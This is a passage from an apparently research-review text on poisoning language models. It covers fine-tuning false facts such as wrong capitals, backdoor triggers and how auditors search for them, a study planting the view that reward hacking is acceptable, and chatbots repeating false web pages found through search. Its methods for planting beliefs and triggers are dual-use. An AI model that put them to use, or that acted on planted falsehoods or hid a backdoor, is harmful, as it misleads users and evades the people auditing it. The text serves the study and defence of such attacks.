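| Paris (true) | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Berlin (false) | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| Rome | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no |

The program picks the card whose pattern differs least from the model's answers, so a single wrong answer can never change the choice. If the model follows the Paris pattern except for a "yes" to Q6, its answers differ from the Paris pattern in one place and from the Berlin pattern in three, and the program still picks Paris.

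Paris and Berlin have different answers only on Q1, Q2, Q5 and Q6. Berlin beats Paris if the model gives Berlin's answer to at least three of these, or to two and Berlin wins the tie-break. Suppose the model gives Paris's answers to Q1 and Q2 and Berlin's to Q5 and Q6. Its answers then differ from those for Paris, Berlin and Rome in two places each. The program breaks the tie by how strongly the model favoured each answer, and it may well pick Rome. A model that mixes the true and false capitals can therefore lead the program to a third city that no training sentence linked to France.

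The model doesn't write its answers. For a group of cities $C$, the researchers compare the summed log-probabilities of the words "true" and "false":

$$\ell(C) = L(\text{true} \mid q_C) - L(\text{false} \mid q_C).$$

They then ask the same question about the other four cities, $C'$, and combine the two:

$$p = \sigma\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\ell(C) - \ell(C')\right]\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A value of at least 0.5 counts as "yes". If $\ell$ is 3 for the first group and 1 for the second, $p$ is $\sigma(1)$, or 0.73. A model that leans towards "true" whatever the question has a higher $\ell$ for both groups, and the subtraction cancels this out.

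For their two smallest models, Tian and Rizoiu also subtract the disagreement between their two clean models, A and B. If $T(X,Y)$ is the share of boards on which model $X$ leads to the true capital and model $Y$ to the false one, the effect of the poisoned model $P$ beyond ordinary disagreement is

$$T_{\text{excess}} = T(A,P) - \tfrac{1}{2}\left[T(A,B) + T(B,A)\right].$$

### Many false answers, few false choices

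The next table shows the results for eight models after training on 1,000 false statements per targeted capital. The controls received true statements instead.

| Model | False answers on direct probes | False choices: control | False choices: poisoned | Correct choices: control | Correct choices: poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% | 21.3% | 56.5% | 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 100.0% | 1.6% | 5.6% | 88.7% | 85.1% |
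| Qwen2.5 3B | 97.2% | 1.8% | 4.9% | 91.4% | 87.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.4% | 2.4% | 6.8% | 84.7% | 79.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.4% | 1.1% | 2.8% | 95.8% | 88.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98.6% | 3.1% | 13.4% | 88.1% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 99.6% | 0.3% | 2.7% | 99.4% | 96.1% |
| Kimi Linear 48B | 95.8% | 2.6% | 6.4% | 84.2% | 78.9% |

The poisoned models preferred the false capital on 95.8% to 100% of direct probes, but false choices in the game rose by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. The gap is clearest in Qwen3.5 9B, whose control picked the right card on 99.4% of boards, so it can do the task. After poisoning, it preferred the false capital almost every time on direct probes, yet its answers still led to the true capital on 96.1% of boards. The largest increase, in Qwen2.5 0.5B, is harder to interpret because its control was right on little more than half of the boards.

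For that small model, the excess measure gives 8.9 points instead of 14.4. Part of the difference comes from boards where the clean model had already led to a different wrong card. The paper describes the 21.3% as an average over five training runs in one place and three in another.

Most of the gap arises before the program applies its rule. The poisoned 0.5B model chose the false capital on 100% of direct probes and 94.5% of the time when choosing among all eight cities. On a single yes-or-no question that separated the two capitals, it favoured the false one on 42.4% of boards, compared with 27% to 29% for clean models. The experiment is therefore mainly evidence that a planted fact carries over poorly to a different kind of question, and provides less evidence about decision-making itself.

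Tian and Rizoiu say that accuracy fell by more than the rise in false choices explains. This holds for seven of the eight models. The exception is Qwen2.5 1.5B, which lost 3.6 points of accuracy while its false choices rose by 4.0. In four of the seven, the loss of accuracy exceeded the rise in false choices by at most 1.5 points. Only Qwen2.5 0.5B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B made many more errors with cards other than the false capital, and Gemma 2 9B's rate of these errors rose by 16 points.

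These extra errors can have two causes. In the 0.5B model, accuracy fell from 68.7% to 54.7% on questions that separate the true and false capitals, but rose slightly on questions that put both in the same group. This fits the mixture of true and false answers that led to Rome in the example. Gemma lost accuracy on both kinds of question, by 13 and 19 points, in a single run with 128 false statements per capital. This looks more like a general loss of skill at such questions.

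Increasing the dose to 4,000 false statements per capital didn't close the gap, and the six models tested still made the false choice only 5.3% to 19.6% of the time. Even 1,000 statements was a very high dose, with false sentences accounting for about 35% of the training tokens in the two smallest models.

Passing the direct probe gave little assurance that decisions were unaffected. In the 0.5B model trained on 500 statements per capital, 15 of the 33 cases still passed the probe, but they accounted for 26 of the 63 boards that flipped from the true to the false capital. After subtracting ordinary disagreement, the effect was 6.1 points for facts that passed and 6.6 points for facts that failed. The 95% interval for the difference is wide, from −6.5 to +5.0 points, so the probe may still have some predictive value that 33 cases are too few to detect.

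### Preferred answers and written answers

A model can write a false answer even when the true answer has a higher probability score. Tian and Rizoiu compared written answers with probability scores in Qwen2.5 1.5B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, with one training run each. Llama wrote a false capital 17 times, and in 10 of those cases the true capital had the higher score. The same happened five times with Gemma and once with Qwen. The false capital never had the higher score when a model wrote the true one.

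One possible reason is that the score covers only a city name placed directly after the prompt. A chat model can begin its reply with other words, and by the time it reaches the name, the false capital may be more probable.

Neither a short nor a long reply is always the stricter test. When asked for a city name, the poisoned Qwen gave the false capital in 11 of 12 replies, but when asked for a descriptive sentence, it gave 12 correct replies out of 12. Llama showed the reverse pattern.

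Asking a model to spell out its steps can also bring a planted fact into an answer that would otherwise have been correct. In one test, a poisoned model was asked for the currency used in the capital of Chile. It gave the Chilean peso when asked only for the answer, but when asked to name the capital first, it named Berlin and then gave the euro. Across 231 such questions about currencies and continents, the poisoned 1.5B models gave the answer that matched the false capital 63 times when they had to name the capital first and once when they did not.

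Models can recall a country's currency without recalling its capital, which probably explains the correct short answers. Only four prompts, all from one model, passed the strictest checks, which included requiring the clean model to answer correctly in both formats. The test shows that a planted fact can enter an answer this way, but not how often this would happen in ordinary use.

### Retraining on the truth

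Tian and Rizoiu tested whether training a model on correct facts removes planted falsehoods. They first trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on text in which false statements replaced all the true ones about 11 capitals. They then trained it for another 2,048 steps, or about 2.1 million tokens, with the true statements restored. They gave a clean model the same extra training. They repeated the experiment three times with different sets of capitals.

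In direct probes after the correction, the formerly poisoned models preferred the true capital in 96.4% to 100% of comparisons. But their accuracy in the game averaged 10.8%, slightly below the 12.5% expected from picking a card at random. The clean models scored 88.4% after identical training.

The abstract describes this as a correction that restores the fact "but not the decisions built on it". That is misleading, because the poisoned models picked the right card on 81.1% to 93.5% of boards before the correction and lost the ability to play the game during it.

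Few of the new errors involved the planted falsehood, with only 25 of 825 boards leading to the false capital. On 696 boards, the program picked the wrong card even though the model preferred the true capital under all five wordings of the direct probe. The model answered "true" about half the time, whether or not that was correct.

Extra training alone can't explain the collapse, because the clean models didn't collapse after it. The researchers also gave both kinds of model an equal amount of training on text that didn't mention the targeted countries. Compared with that training, the correction lowered the poisoned models' scores by 67.3, 27.3 and 72.4 points more than the clean models' scores in the three runs. One plausible explanation is that a poisoned model has to change its weights much more to relearn the true capitals, which disrupts other abilities.

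It isn't clear how general this is. The original plan covered nine combinations of three models and three kinds of fact (capitals, atomic numbers and postal abbreviations). In six, the clean models couldn't play the game well enough to begin with. Of the other three, only Qwen with capitals had clean models that stayed competent throughout.

The effect was also much weaker when the researchers added false statements without removing the true ones, which is closer to what an outsider could do to a web-scale training set. In this setting, correction restored the preference for the true capital in 98.8% of comparisons, while accuracy in the game fell from 88.8% to 82.7%. Poisoned models sometimes did better than clean ones and sometimes worse.

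Some trace of the falsehood remained even after correction. When a prompt told the corrected models to use the false capital, the formerly poisoned ones chose it on 125 of 165 boards and the clean ones on 72. The formerly poisoned models also had a weaker preference for the true capital than the clean models, which a simple count of true and false answers would not show.

Further training on text about other countries did not remove the false capitals. After 2,048 steps, 146 of 165 answers began with a false capital, up from 121.

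### A false story without its number

Real misinformation usually contains more than one claim. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts said that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police said they had taken legal action, including cautions, against 183 people and had charged 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires. The posts got both the number and the nature of the cases wrong.

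Tian and Rizoiu trained models on data that included 100 passages from such posts. These passages made up 1.76% of the training tokens, a far lower dose than in the capital experiments. The model is listed as Qwen2.5 1.5B in the appendix but as Qwen3.5 in the main text. The researchers then asked the models for summaries, opinions and short briefings about the fires. Ten of the 12 prompts did not mention arson.

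| Training text | Answers that claimed arrests for arson |
|---|---|
| False posts | 15 of 36 |
| Corrected posts | 3 of 36 |
| Neutral background text | 1 of 36 |

Two annotators agreed on this label for every answer. The three training runs produced 5, 2 and 8 false claims in 12 answers each, but neither control produced more than one in any run. Thirteen of the 15 claims answered prompts that did not mention arson.

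Only seven of these 15 answers gave the number 183. Others mentioned 13, 18 or 133 arrests. Searching the answers for "183" would have missed more than half of the false stories.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the number and the legal wording separately. Each condition produced 12 answers, four from each of three training runs.

| Passages said that police had | Answers claiming arrests for arson | Answers giving 183 |
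|---|---|---|
| charged 24 people | 0 | 0 |
| arrested 24 people for arson | 7 | 0 |
| charged 183 people | 0 | 5 |
| arrested 183 people for arson | 8 | 5 |

The models learned the false number and the false story separately. Even models trained on passages with the correct number produced the arson story if the passages described the cases as arrests. One of these models gave the right figure, "24 people", but wrote that police had arrested them for arson. A test of this claim therefore needs one label for the number and another for what supposedly happened to the people.

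Tian and Rizoiu also tested decisions that depend only on the number. They asked how many people police had charged over deliberately lit fires, then checked whether the reply exceeded 50 and whether it exceeded 100. The correct answer, 24, exceeds neither. As training continued, the false answer 183 fell from 22 to 3 of 48 replies, but wrong decisions rose from 78 to 86 of 96. They conclude that the models lost the exact figure but kept the information that it was large.

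The control weakens this interpretation. Models trained on neutral text also moved towards 133, and their wrong decisions rose from 55 to 68. The gap between the two groups narrowed from 23 wrong decisions to 18. The posts still appear to have had an effect at the end, but they can't explain why errors increased during training. No model gave the correct number at the end, not even those trained on the corrected posts.

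The study covers only one family of real claims and one small model, so results may differ for other stories. It does show that a false account can turn up in a model's ordinary writing even when the prompt doesn't ask about it. Clinicians' reviews of text from poisoned medical models also suggest this.

### Planted facts under challenge

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, uses planted false facts. They wanted to control what a model treats as true for safety research, but their tests also suit poisoning. They planted 24 false facts, one at a time, by synthetic document fine-tuning. This method trains a model on thousands of varied, machine-written documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that all treat a claim as true.

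One of the claims was that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. Three tests checked whether the model used it without a direct question:

- Downstream tasks required a product that depended on the fact, such as code for a smart oven.
- Causal questions concerned a consequence, such as safety rules in a commercial bakery.
- Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations from several assumptions, required a figure such as a bakery's maintenance budget.

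The trained models used most of the false facts in all three kinds of task. They were less reliable at using facts that contradict basic knowledge, such as a false law of gravity, which the study calls egregious. Models edited with AlphaEdit, a recent method that changes weights directly, generally failed to use the planted facts. Planting tended to work better when the original model already gave the false answer a higher probability, which accounted for about 60% of the variation in success on most measures. An attacker would therefore find it easier to plant a plausible falsehood than an absurd one.

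The researchers also tested whether challenging the models would correct the false facts. They told the models that recent training had included something false and asked for answers based on common sense. They asked the models to find the error in a passage that contained the false fact, and had another model argue against the fact over four turns. Plausible falsehoods mostly persisted through all three challenges. A model trained to say that Kansas voters passed a 2022 amendment on abortion, which they in fact rejected, defended the false result throughout the debate.

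Longer reasoning made little difference. Qwen3 32B switched between the true and false versions partway through its reasoning in at most about 10% of cases, even when the prompt asked it to look for contradictions. The tests stopped at 1,200 tokens of reasoning because the model began to repeat itself beyond that. Current models can reason productively for much longer, so this result may not hold for them.

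Some false facts affected a model's behavior on one test but not on another. A model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but could still identify it as false in someone else's text. A researcher who had run only one of these tests could have reported that the training had worked or that it had failed, depending on the test.

Contrary evidence weakened the planted facts most. When a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth, the models gave the false version much less often. But the original model adopted the falsehood about as readily when the search supported it. The test therefore measures how readily a model follows its sources at least as much as how firmly training had planted the fact. In the bushfire study, a prompt that explained the correct legal categories likewise removed the arrest claim from all 12 answers it was tried on.

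### Documents that warn of their own falsehood

A fact-check may repeat a false claim in order to reject it. In 2026, researchers tested whether models learn such claims anyway, and named the effect "negation neglect". The Czech news report *AI si zapamatovala nesmysl lépe než upozornění, že jde o lež* (cdr.cz) describes the experiment.

The researchers trained several models on thousands of realistic documents they had written based on six absurd claims, such as that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. For a Qwen model, the average acceptance rate across the six claims was as follows.

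| Training documents | Acceptance of the false claims |
|---|---|
| None | 2.5% |
| Documents presenting the claims as true | 92.4% |
| The same kind of documents with warnings that the claims are false | 88.6% |
| Documents with specific corrections, such as the real winner's name | 39.9% |

The warnings stood at the start of a document or beside particular sentences. Neither repeating them nor labelling the documents as fiction helped. Acceptance of the claim fell sharply only when the denial was part of the sentence itself, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win". The claim also affected the model's inferences. When asked who would win a 100-metre race against Sheeran in 2024, the model answered that Sheeran would win easily.

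Slocum and colleagues had found something similar when they added a notice that a document was synthetic and meant to plant a falsehood. The notice had little or no effect on belief in plausible claims but weakened belief in egregious ones. The Olympic claim also seems egregious, but the warnings barely reduced belief in it. The two findings may conflict less than they appear to, because a false sports result contradicts far less of a model's training data than a false law of gravity does. The studies also used different models and documents.

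If researchers made a control dataset by adding warnings to poisoned documents, the control model could therefore learn the same falsehoods, and the poison would appear to have almost no effect. The bushfire study avoided this by rewriting the posts to state the correct facts.

They also make poisoned documents harder to count. A filter that removes only text endorsing a false claim would leave behind fact-checks that repeat it, and some of those could have much the same effect as the endorsements.

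### Why the studies reach different results

All these studies found that a planted fact can affect a model's text or choices even when the model isn't asked about it, but how often this happened varied between studies. The planted facts about capitals rarely changed which card the model chose, while Slocum and colleagues' plausible facts usually carried over to related tasks. Differences in the training text probably explain part of this variation.

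Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and changed only how varied they were. Greater variety had little effect on answers to direct questions but greatly increased the model's use of the fact in indirect tasks. Tian and Rizoiu's training sentences about capitals followed only five templates. Such repetition may be enough to change the answer to a direct probe without changing much else. Two attacks with equal scores on a direct probe could therefore cause very different amounts of harm.

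The tests also count different things.

| Test | Counts as an effect | Cases included in the rate |
|---|---|---|
| "Guess the Capital" | The program picks the false capital | All boards |
| Bushfire prompts | The answer claims arrests for arson | All answers |
| Slocum and colleagues' tasks | A model judge finds the reply closer to the false version | Only replies the judge could classify |

Leaving out unclear replies can raise the reported rate, as it does for direct probes. Such replies are likely to be more common in indirect tasks, where the fact may never come up. The game always produces a choice, so it can't show whether a model would have avoided the subject or expressed doubt.

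Training on varied documents does not always change how a model acts. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that synthetic documents about factory farming, insecure gig work and medical overdiagnosis changed models' attitudes on direct questions but not their behaviour in downstream tasks. These documents were meant to shift opinions, and an opinion may influence a task less than a specific fact such as an oven temperature.

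Training of this kind can also do damage that neither a task about the fact nor an ordinary benchmark would detect. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained versions of Qwen3 8B, each on 10,000 documents about one false fact. The trained models' scores on MMLU, GPQA and GSM8K stayed within the original model's normal variation, but the models became worse at telling real things from invented ones.

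To measure this, the researchers asked the model whether a named thing was real or fictional and recorded the probability of "real". They averaged it over 24 real things and subtracted the average for 24 fictional ones, so a perfect score is 1 and a score of 0 means the model can't tell them apart. The fictional set included famous names, such as Hogwarts, and names that no model could have seen, such as the Ondari River. The researchers compared the tampered model with the original, so the drop in score could come from training on so much invented detail rather than from the false fact itself.

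Later training may expose further differences. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) planted a view instead of a fact in Llama 3.3 70B. The view was that reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, is acceptable. The model expressed this view when asked, applied it in related tasks and maintained it in debates. Slocum and colleagues used largely the same tests.

The researchers then trained the model on programming tasks that rewarded such exploits. This usually makes a model misbehave in other ways too, but a prompt saying that the exploits are acceptable prevents it. The planted view did not have the same effect as the prompt. Models with the planted view scored 0.37 to 0.55 on a scale of misbehaviour across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models without it. The documents did steer later behaviour as intended when they linked reward hacking to particular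 ethical views that the model had not already associated with it.

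## What published studies report and what outside auditors can check

Few studies of poisoned models include as many tests as those above. Two reviews of published papers give an idea of what researchers usually measure and leave out. Outside auditors can check even less because they usually receive a finished model without its training data or a control model trained on clean data.

### A review of 65 attack papers

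For their systematic review, Fendley and colleagues searched the Semantic Scholar database for computer science and linguistics papers released since 2018. The title or abstract had to contain a word about poisoning, one about language models and one about training. The reviewers screened the matches, read the remaining papers in full, kept 65 and recorded 34 traits of each.

The search terms for poisoning were "trojan", "backdoor", "trigger" and any word beginning with "poison". The search would have missed a paper that described its attack only as misinformation or model editing, so the review may under-represent attacks that plant false facts. Many of the 65 papers are about attacks on models that classify text, such as those that label customer reviews as positive or negative.

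Of the reviewed papers, 39 covered stealthy inputs or outputs, 35 covered defences, and 28 covered the amount of poison needed. Only 23 examined whether the attack survives further training, although most people use models that have been trained further. The reviewers recorded each model's performance on its original task before and after poisoning, but they don't report how many papers provided these scores.

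Fendley and colleagues define seven measures, including attack success and clean performance, which is the average score on untouched test data for the task under attack. Clean performance is narrower than capability retention, because a poisoned sentiment classifier can keep a perfect score on ordinary reviews while losing untested abilities. The review therefore allows for several clean measures instead of one. It has no separate measure for spillover.

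The review's form for recording results also mixes two baselines. Its field for "pre-poisoning" performance accepts either the score of a clean-trained control or, for attacks on fine-tuning, the score of the base model before poisoning. Only a comparison with the base model includes the effect of ordinary training, as the three-model identity shows, so anyone who pools these scores across papers needs to know which baseline each paper used.

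The term "stealthiness" has a similar problem. Fendley and colleagues found that some papers use it for poison that is hard to detect and others for poison that makes up a small share of the data. PoisonBench's stealth score measures a third property, spillover.

### Nine common pitfalls

Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Shadows*, looked for nine pitfalls in 72 papers on language models and security, published in 2023 and 2024 at eight leading security and software engineering conferences. Two reviewers judged each paper independently, then resolved their differences. Every paper had at least one pitfall, in whole or in part.

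The table counts the papers in which a pitfall was present throughout. The last column applies each pitfall to poisoning experiments.

| Pitfall | Papers (of 72) | Possible effect on a poisoning result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version not stated | 53 | Nobody can repeat the test on the same model |
| Test data leaked into training | 15 | Memorised answers inflate benchmark scores |
| Input cut to fit the model's limit | 14 | The model may never receive the trigger |
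| Findings extended to untested models | 14 | A small model's result may not hold for a large one |
| One fixed or unsuitable prompt | 13 | The wording may decide whether the false answer appears |
| Training on model-written text | 10 | The synthetic style may change the model by itself |
| Unchecked labels from a model | 8 | The judge's errors change the attack rate |
| Reliance on irrelevant patterns | 4 | The model may react to the poison's style, not its content |
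| Unchecked web data | 3 | The "clean" control may contain poison too |

These counts are conservative. Including papers where a pitfall was likely or affected only part of the work raises the count from 15 to 47 for data leakage and from 14 to 34 for findings extended to other models without support. Authors discussed only 15.7% of cases, and none discussed the missing model versions. The counts are not error rates for poisoning research, because only about half of the papers concern the security of language models themselves, and poisoning is just one topic within that half.

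Copies of the same model from different sources can behave very differently. Evertz and colleagues gave CodeLlama 7B a secret and attacked it with hostile prompts. They tested two copies from different sources, both compressed to 4 bits per weight. One revealed the secret in 15.5% of attempts and the other in 58.2%. Researchers who took their base model from one source and their poisoned model from the other could mistake such a gap for an effect of the poison.

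The version of a model judge also matters. In a test of hate-speech detection, one version of GPT-4 detected 82% of the hateful posts and another detected 41%. A study that reports only that "GPT-4" graded the answers omits the version, which could change the attack rate it measures.

The list omits two weaknesses found in many of the poisoning studies above, the lack of a clean-trained control and reliance on a single training run. A paper could avoid all nine pitfalls and still leave unclear whether the poison caused a lower score.

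### What an auditor can measure without a control

If a hospital downloads a model that is supposed to be an exact copy of a public one, an auditor can check for tampering by comparing its files with those of the public model. This would have exposed the edited model in PoisonGPT without testing its answers about the moon.

Further training also changes a model's weights, so a difference from the original weights doesn't by itself show tampering. An auditor can still compare the model's answers with the truth, but is unlikely to find a single planted falsehood by chance. A random sample of 1,000 questions from a pool of 100,000 facts has a 1% chance of including a particular targeted fact. Auditing is much easier when only certain errors would do serious harm. A hospital, for example, could check every dose on a list of 500 drugs, using several wordings for each.

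A wrong dose from a model would be a good reason not to use it, but it wouldn't prove an attack, since models also make ordinary mistakes. Tampering becomes more plausible if the model gives the same wrong dose however the question is worded, while comparable models get it right. Even then, an accidental error repeated in the fine-tuning data could produce the same pattern.

An auditor can test for a backdoor by comparing a model's answers with and without a possible trigger. This doesn't require a second model, but finding the trigger is difficult.

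### Searching for an unknown trigger

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, tested whether an auditor could find a backdoor in a language model. Their auditor has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data or clean reference model and does not know whether the model is poisoned. The researchers built about 800 backdoored models from six open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The attacks made the models comply with harmful requests, label unsafe prompts as safe, write in a very negative tone, or disparage a particular person.

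The most successful method was a simple search. The researchers added the real trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens, inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts, and ranked the candidates by how often the bad behaviour followed. Across 28 combinations of model and attack, the real trigger ranked first in 14 and in the top three in 17. Three methods that used the model's gradients to construct a trigger never recovered the planted one.

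This test is easier than a real audit because the candidates always included the trigger, and the researchers inserted it where it had appeared in training. A real auditor would not know the trigger or its position. A trigger of several words would be especially hard to find because there are so many possible phrases.

A high rank can also be weak evidence that a token is the trigger. In one version of Qwen3 4B, the trigger ranked first, but 97% of the random tokens also changed the safety label. In another Qwen3 4B model, where the attack suppressed refusals, the trigger ranked 345th. Some searches may have failed because the attack itself rarely worked, which left little to find. The strongest attack on tone succeeded only 5% of the time in the 7B model and 8% in the 70B model.

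To separate planted triggers from tokens that merely break the model's safeguards, Hughes and colleagues used a second measure. For a candidate $c$, it is

$$\rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(\text{prompt with } c)}{\sigma_1(\text{prompt without } c)}.$$

Here $\sigma_1$ measures how strongly a small change to the input can alter the link between the model's weights and a behaviour such as refusal. If a trigger bypasses the refusal mechanism, $\sigma_1$ falls and the ratio is low. The researchers report that keeping only candidates with a ratio of at most 0.80 removed most of the false hits but almost none of the real triggers.

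The paper gives no counts for this result, and its description of the method sets the threshold at 0.70. It also plots only one average for the planted triggers at each model size, which could hide individual triggers that the filter would miss.

The ratio does not always identify the exact trigger. In a Llama model with a backdoor for "Joe Biden", the names "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" set off the behaviour up to 97% of the time and had ratios of 0.14 to 0.22. This spillover helps auditors because it gives them more ways to find the backdoor in a search.

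The paper's title refers to detecting whether a model has been poisoned, but its main result is how often triggers were recovered from models already known to be poisoned. The paper compares some of these models with clean ones, which show no similar outliers, but it doesn't report how often a clean model would be wrongly flagged. That rate matters because most models an auditor sees are probably clean. If 10 of 1,000 models are poisoned, a test that catches half of them and flags 5% of the clean ones would flag 5 models correctly and about 50 wrongly, so only about one in eleven flagged models would be poisoned.

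Hughes and colleagues also suggest that benchmark scores can reveal tampering. TruthfulQA scores differed by up to 10% between poisoned models and clean models with otherwise matching training, while scores on the other benchmarks changed little. Attacks on refusal lowered the TruthfulQA score, and attacks on tone or against a person raised it. But the auditor they describe has no matching clean model, and a comparison with the base model would also reflect the effects of ordinary fine-tuning.

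None of the attacks planted a false fact. The closest made models write negatively whenever Elon Musk came up, and it needed no special string. The researchers say that a search over tokens can't reveal this attack, and neither can an auditor who doesn't already suspect who the target is. An auditor looking for a false fact that was planted without a trigger would have the same problem.

### Chatbots that repeated false web pages

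In 2026, several news stories seemed to show that commercial chatbots were easy to poison. In *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain described getting them to call him a champion hot-dog eater. He had published an article on his own website about an invented contest in South Dakota and ranked himself first among technology journalists. He told Scientific American, in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, that ChatGPT and Google were repeating the claim within 24 hours.

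The speed makes it very unlikely that this was an attack on training data, although the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) presented it as one in *Poisoning AI Training Data*. Publishing a page doesn't change the weights of a model already in use, and developers don't normally collect new data, retrain a model and release it within a day. A chatbot with web search can find the page and copy from it immediately. Futurism gives this explanation, saying the trick works when a chatbot searches the web because its training data lack an answer.

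According to the passage that Schneier quotes, the chatbots sometimes noted that the article might be a joke. After Germain added a statement that it was not satire, they seemed to take it more seriously for a while. This is also consistent with the chatbots finding the article through search, because a change to a live page can affect the next search but not a model that has already been trained.

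The topic was also unusually easy to dominate because, as Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out, Google's data show practically no searches for it. When another journalist published a rival article naming herself the winner, the chatbot she tried still named Germain. He told Scientific American that the likely reason was additional coverage of his claim, including a BBC article that called it false. Nobody tested this explanation, but it suggests that debunking a hoax can help it in search results.

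AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports a similar case, in which DuckDuckGo's AI summary falsely told users that Donald Trump had died of rabies on June 7, 2026. Members of a Reddit group that tries to mislead AI systems had posted the story. AdNews writes that the company's model "absorbed" it, which sounds as if the model was trained on it.

But the summary cited its sources. According to RTVI's *Обманутый пользователями соцсети ИИ "похоронил" Трампа*, a Russian-language news report, one was a fake local news site with the rabies story. Another was a real ABC News article about an Ohio man who had died of rabies, which mentioned neither Trump nor the vice president. DuckDuckGo admitted that someone had deliberately fooled its search assistant and said it would update the assistant. RTVI notes that the company's chatbot runs on other developers' models, such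 as Claude and GPT-5.4. If the falsehood had been in a model's weights, other products using the same model would probably have repeated it even without a web search.

These cases are good evidence that a chatbot can repeat false information from a web page, but they can't be used to calculate a success rate because nobody reported how many questions they asked or how many answers were false. Filtering out such pages may be difficult. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) tested whether perplexity could distinguish 300 poisoned user posts from 300 clean ones of similar length. The poisoned posts had lower perplexity on average, so a filter that removes improbable text would tend to discard the clean posts and keep the poisoned ones.

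### A test to separate search from training

To find the source of a false answer, a tester should keep the model the same and change only the text it can retrieve. This requires access to the exact model version with search and memory switched off, since a consumer app may search without making it obvious. The tester also saves the search results that led to the false answer and supplies them directly in two further conditions. The table gives the expected results if only one source is responsible.

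| Text available to the model | False web page is the source | Training is the source |
|---|---|---|
| None | No false answer | False answer |
| Saved results with the false page | False answer | False answer |
| Saved results with an unrelated page in its place | No false answer | False answer |

The replacement page should be unrelated because a page stating the truth could hide a planted fact, as often happened in Slocum and colleagues' simulated searches. Testing a chatbot only with its search turned on could miss real poisoning for the same reason.

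Auditors need to test each condition repeatedly, in new conversations and with several wordings. If 100 independent trials without search produce no false answers, the true rate of false answers is probably below 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. That doesn't rule out poisoning, because a planted fact can appear in other tasks even when direct questions don't reveal it.

A false answer given without search also needs a second check, because the model may be guessing. If asked for the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists, a model might invent a winner. If it named Germain and his South Dakota contest, and an earlier version trained before the article appeared did not, that would be stronger evidence that it had learned the claim from the article. The earlier version is an imperfect control because the two versions probably differ in many other ways, but it provides a base rate.

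A false web page can mislead a chatbot that finds it through search now, and it can later enter the training data of a new model. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes corrupting future models as the movement's goal. To find out whether the movement had succeeded, testers would have to question later models with search switched off.
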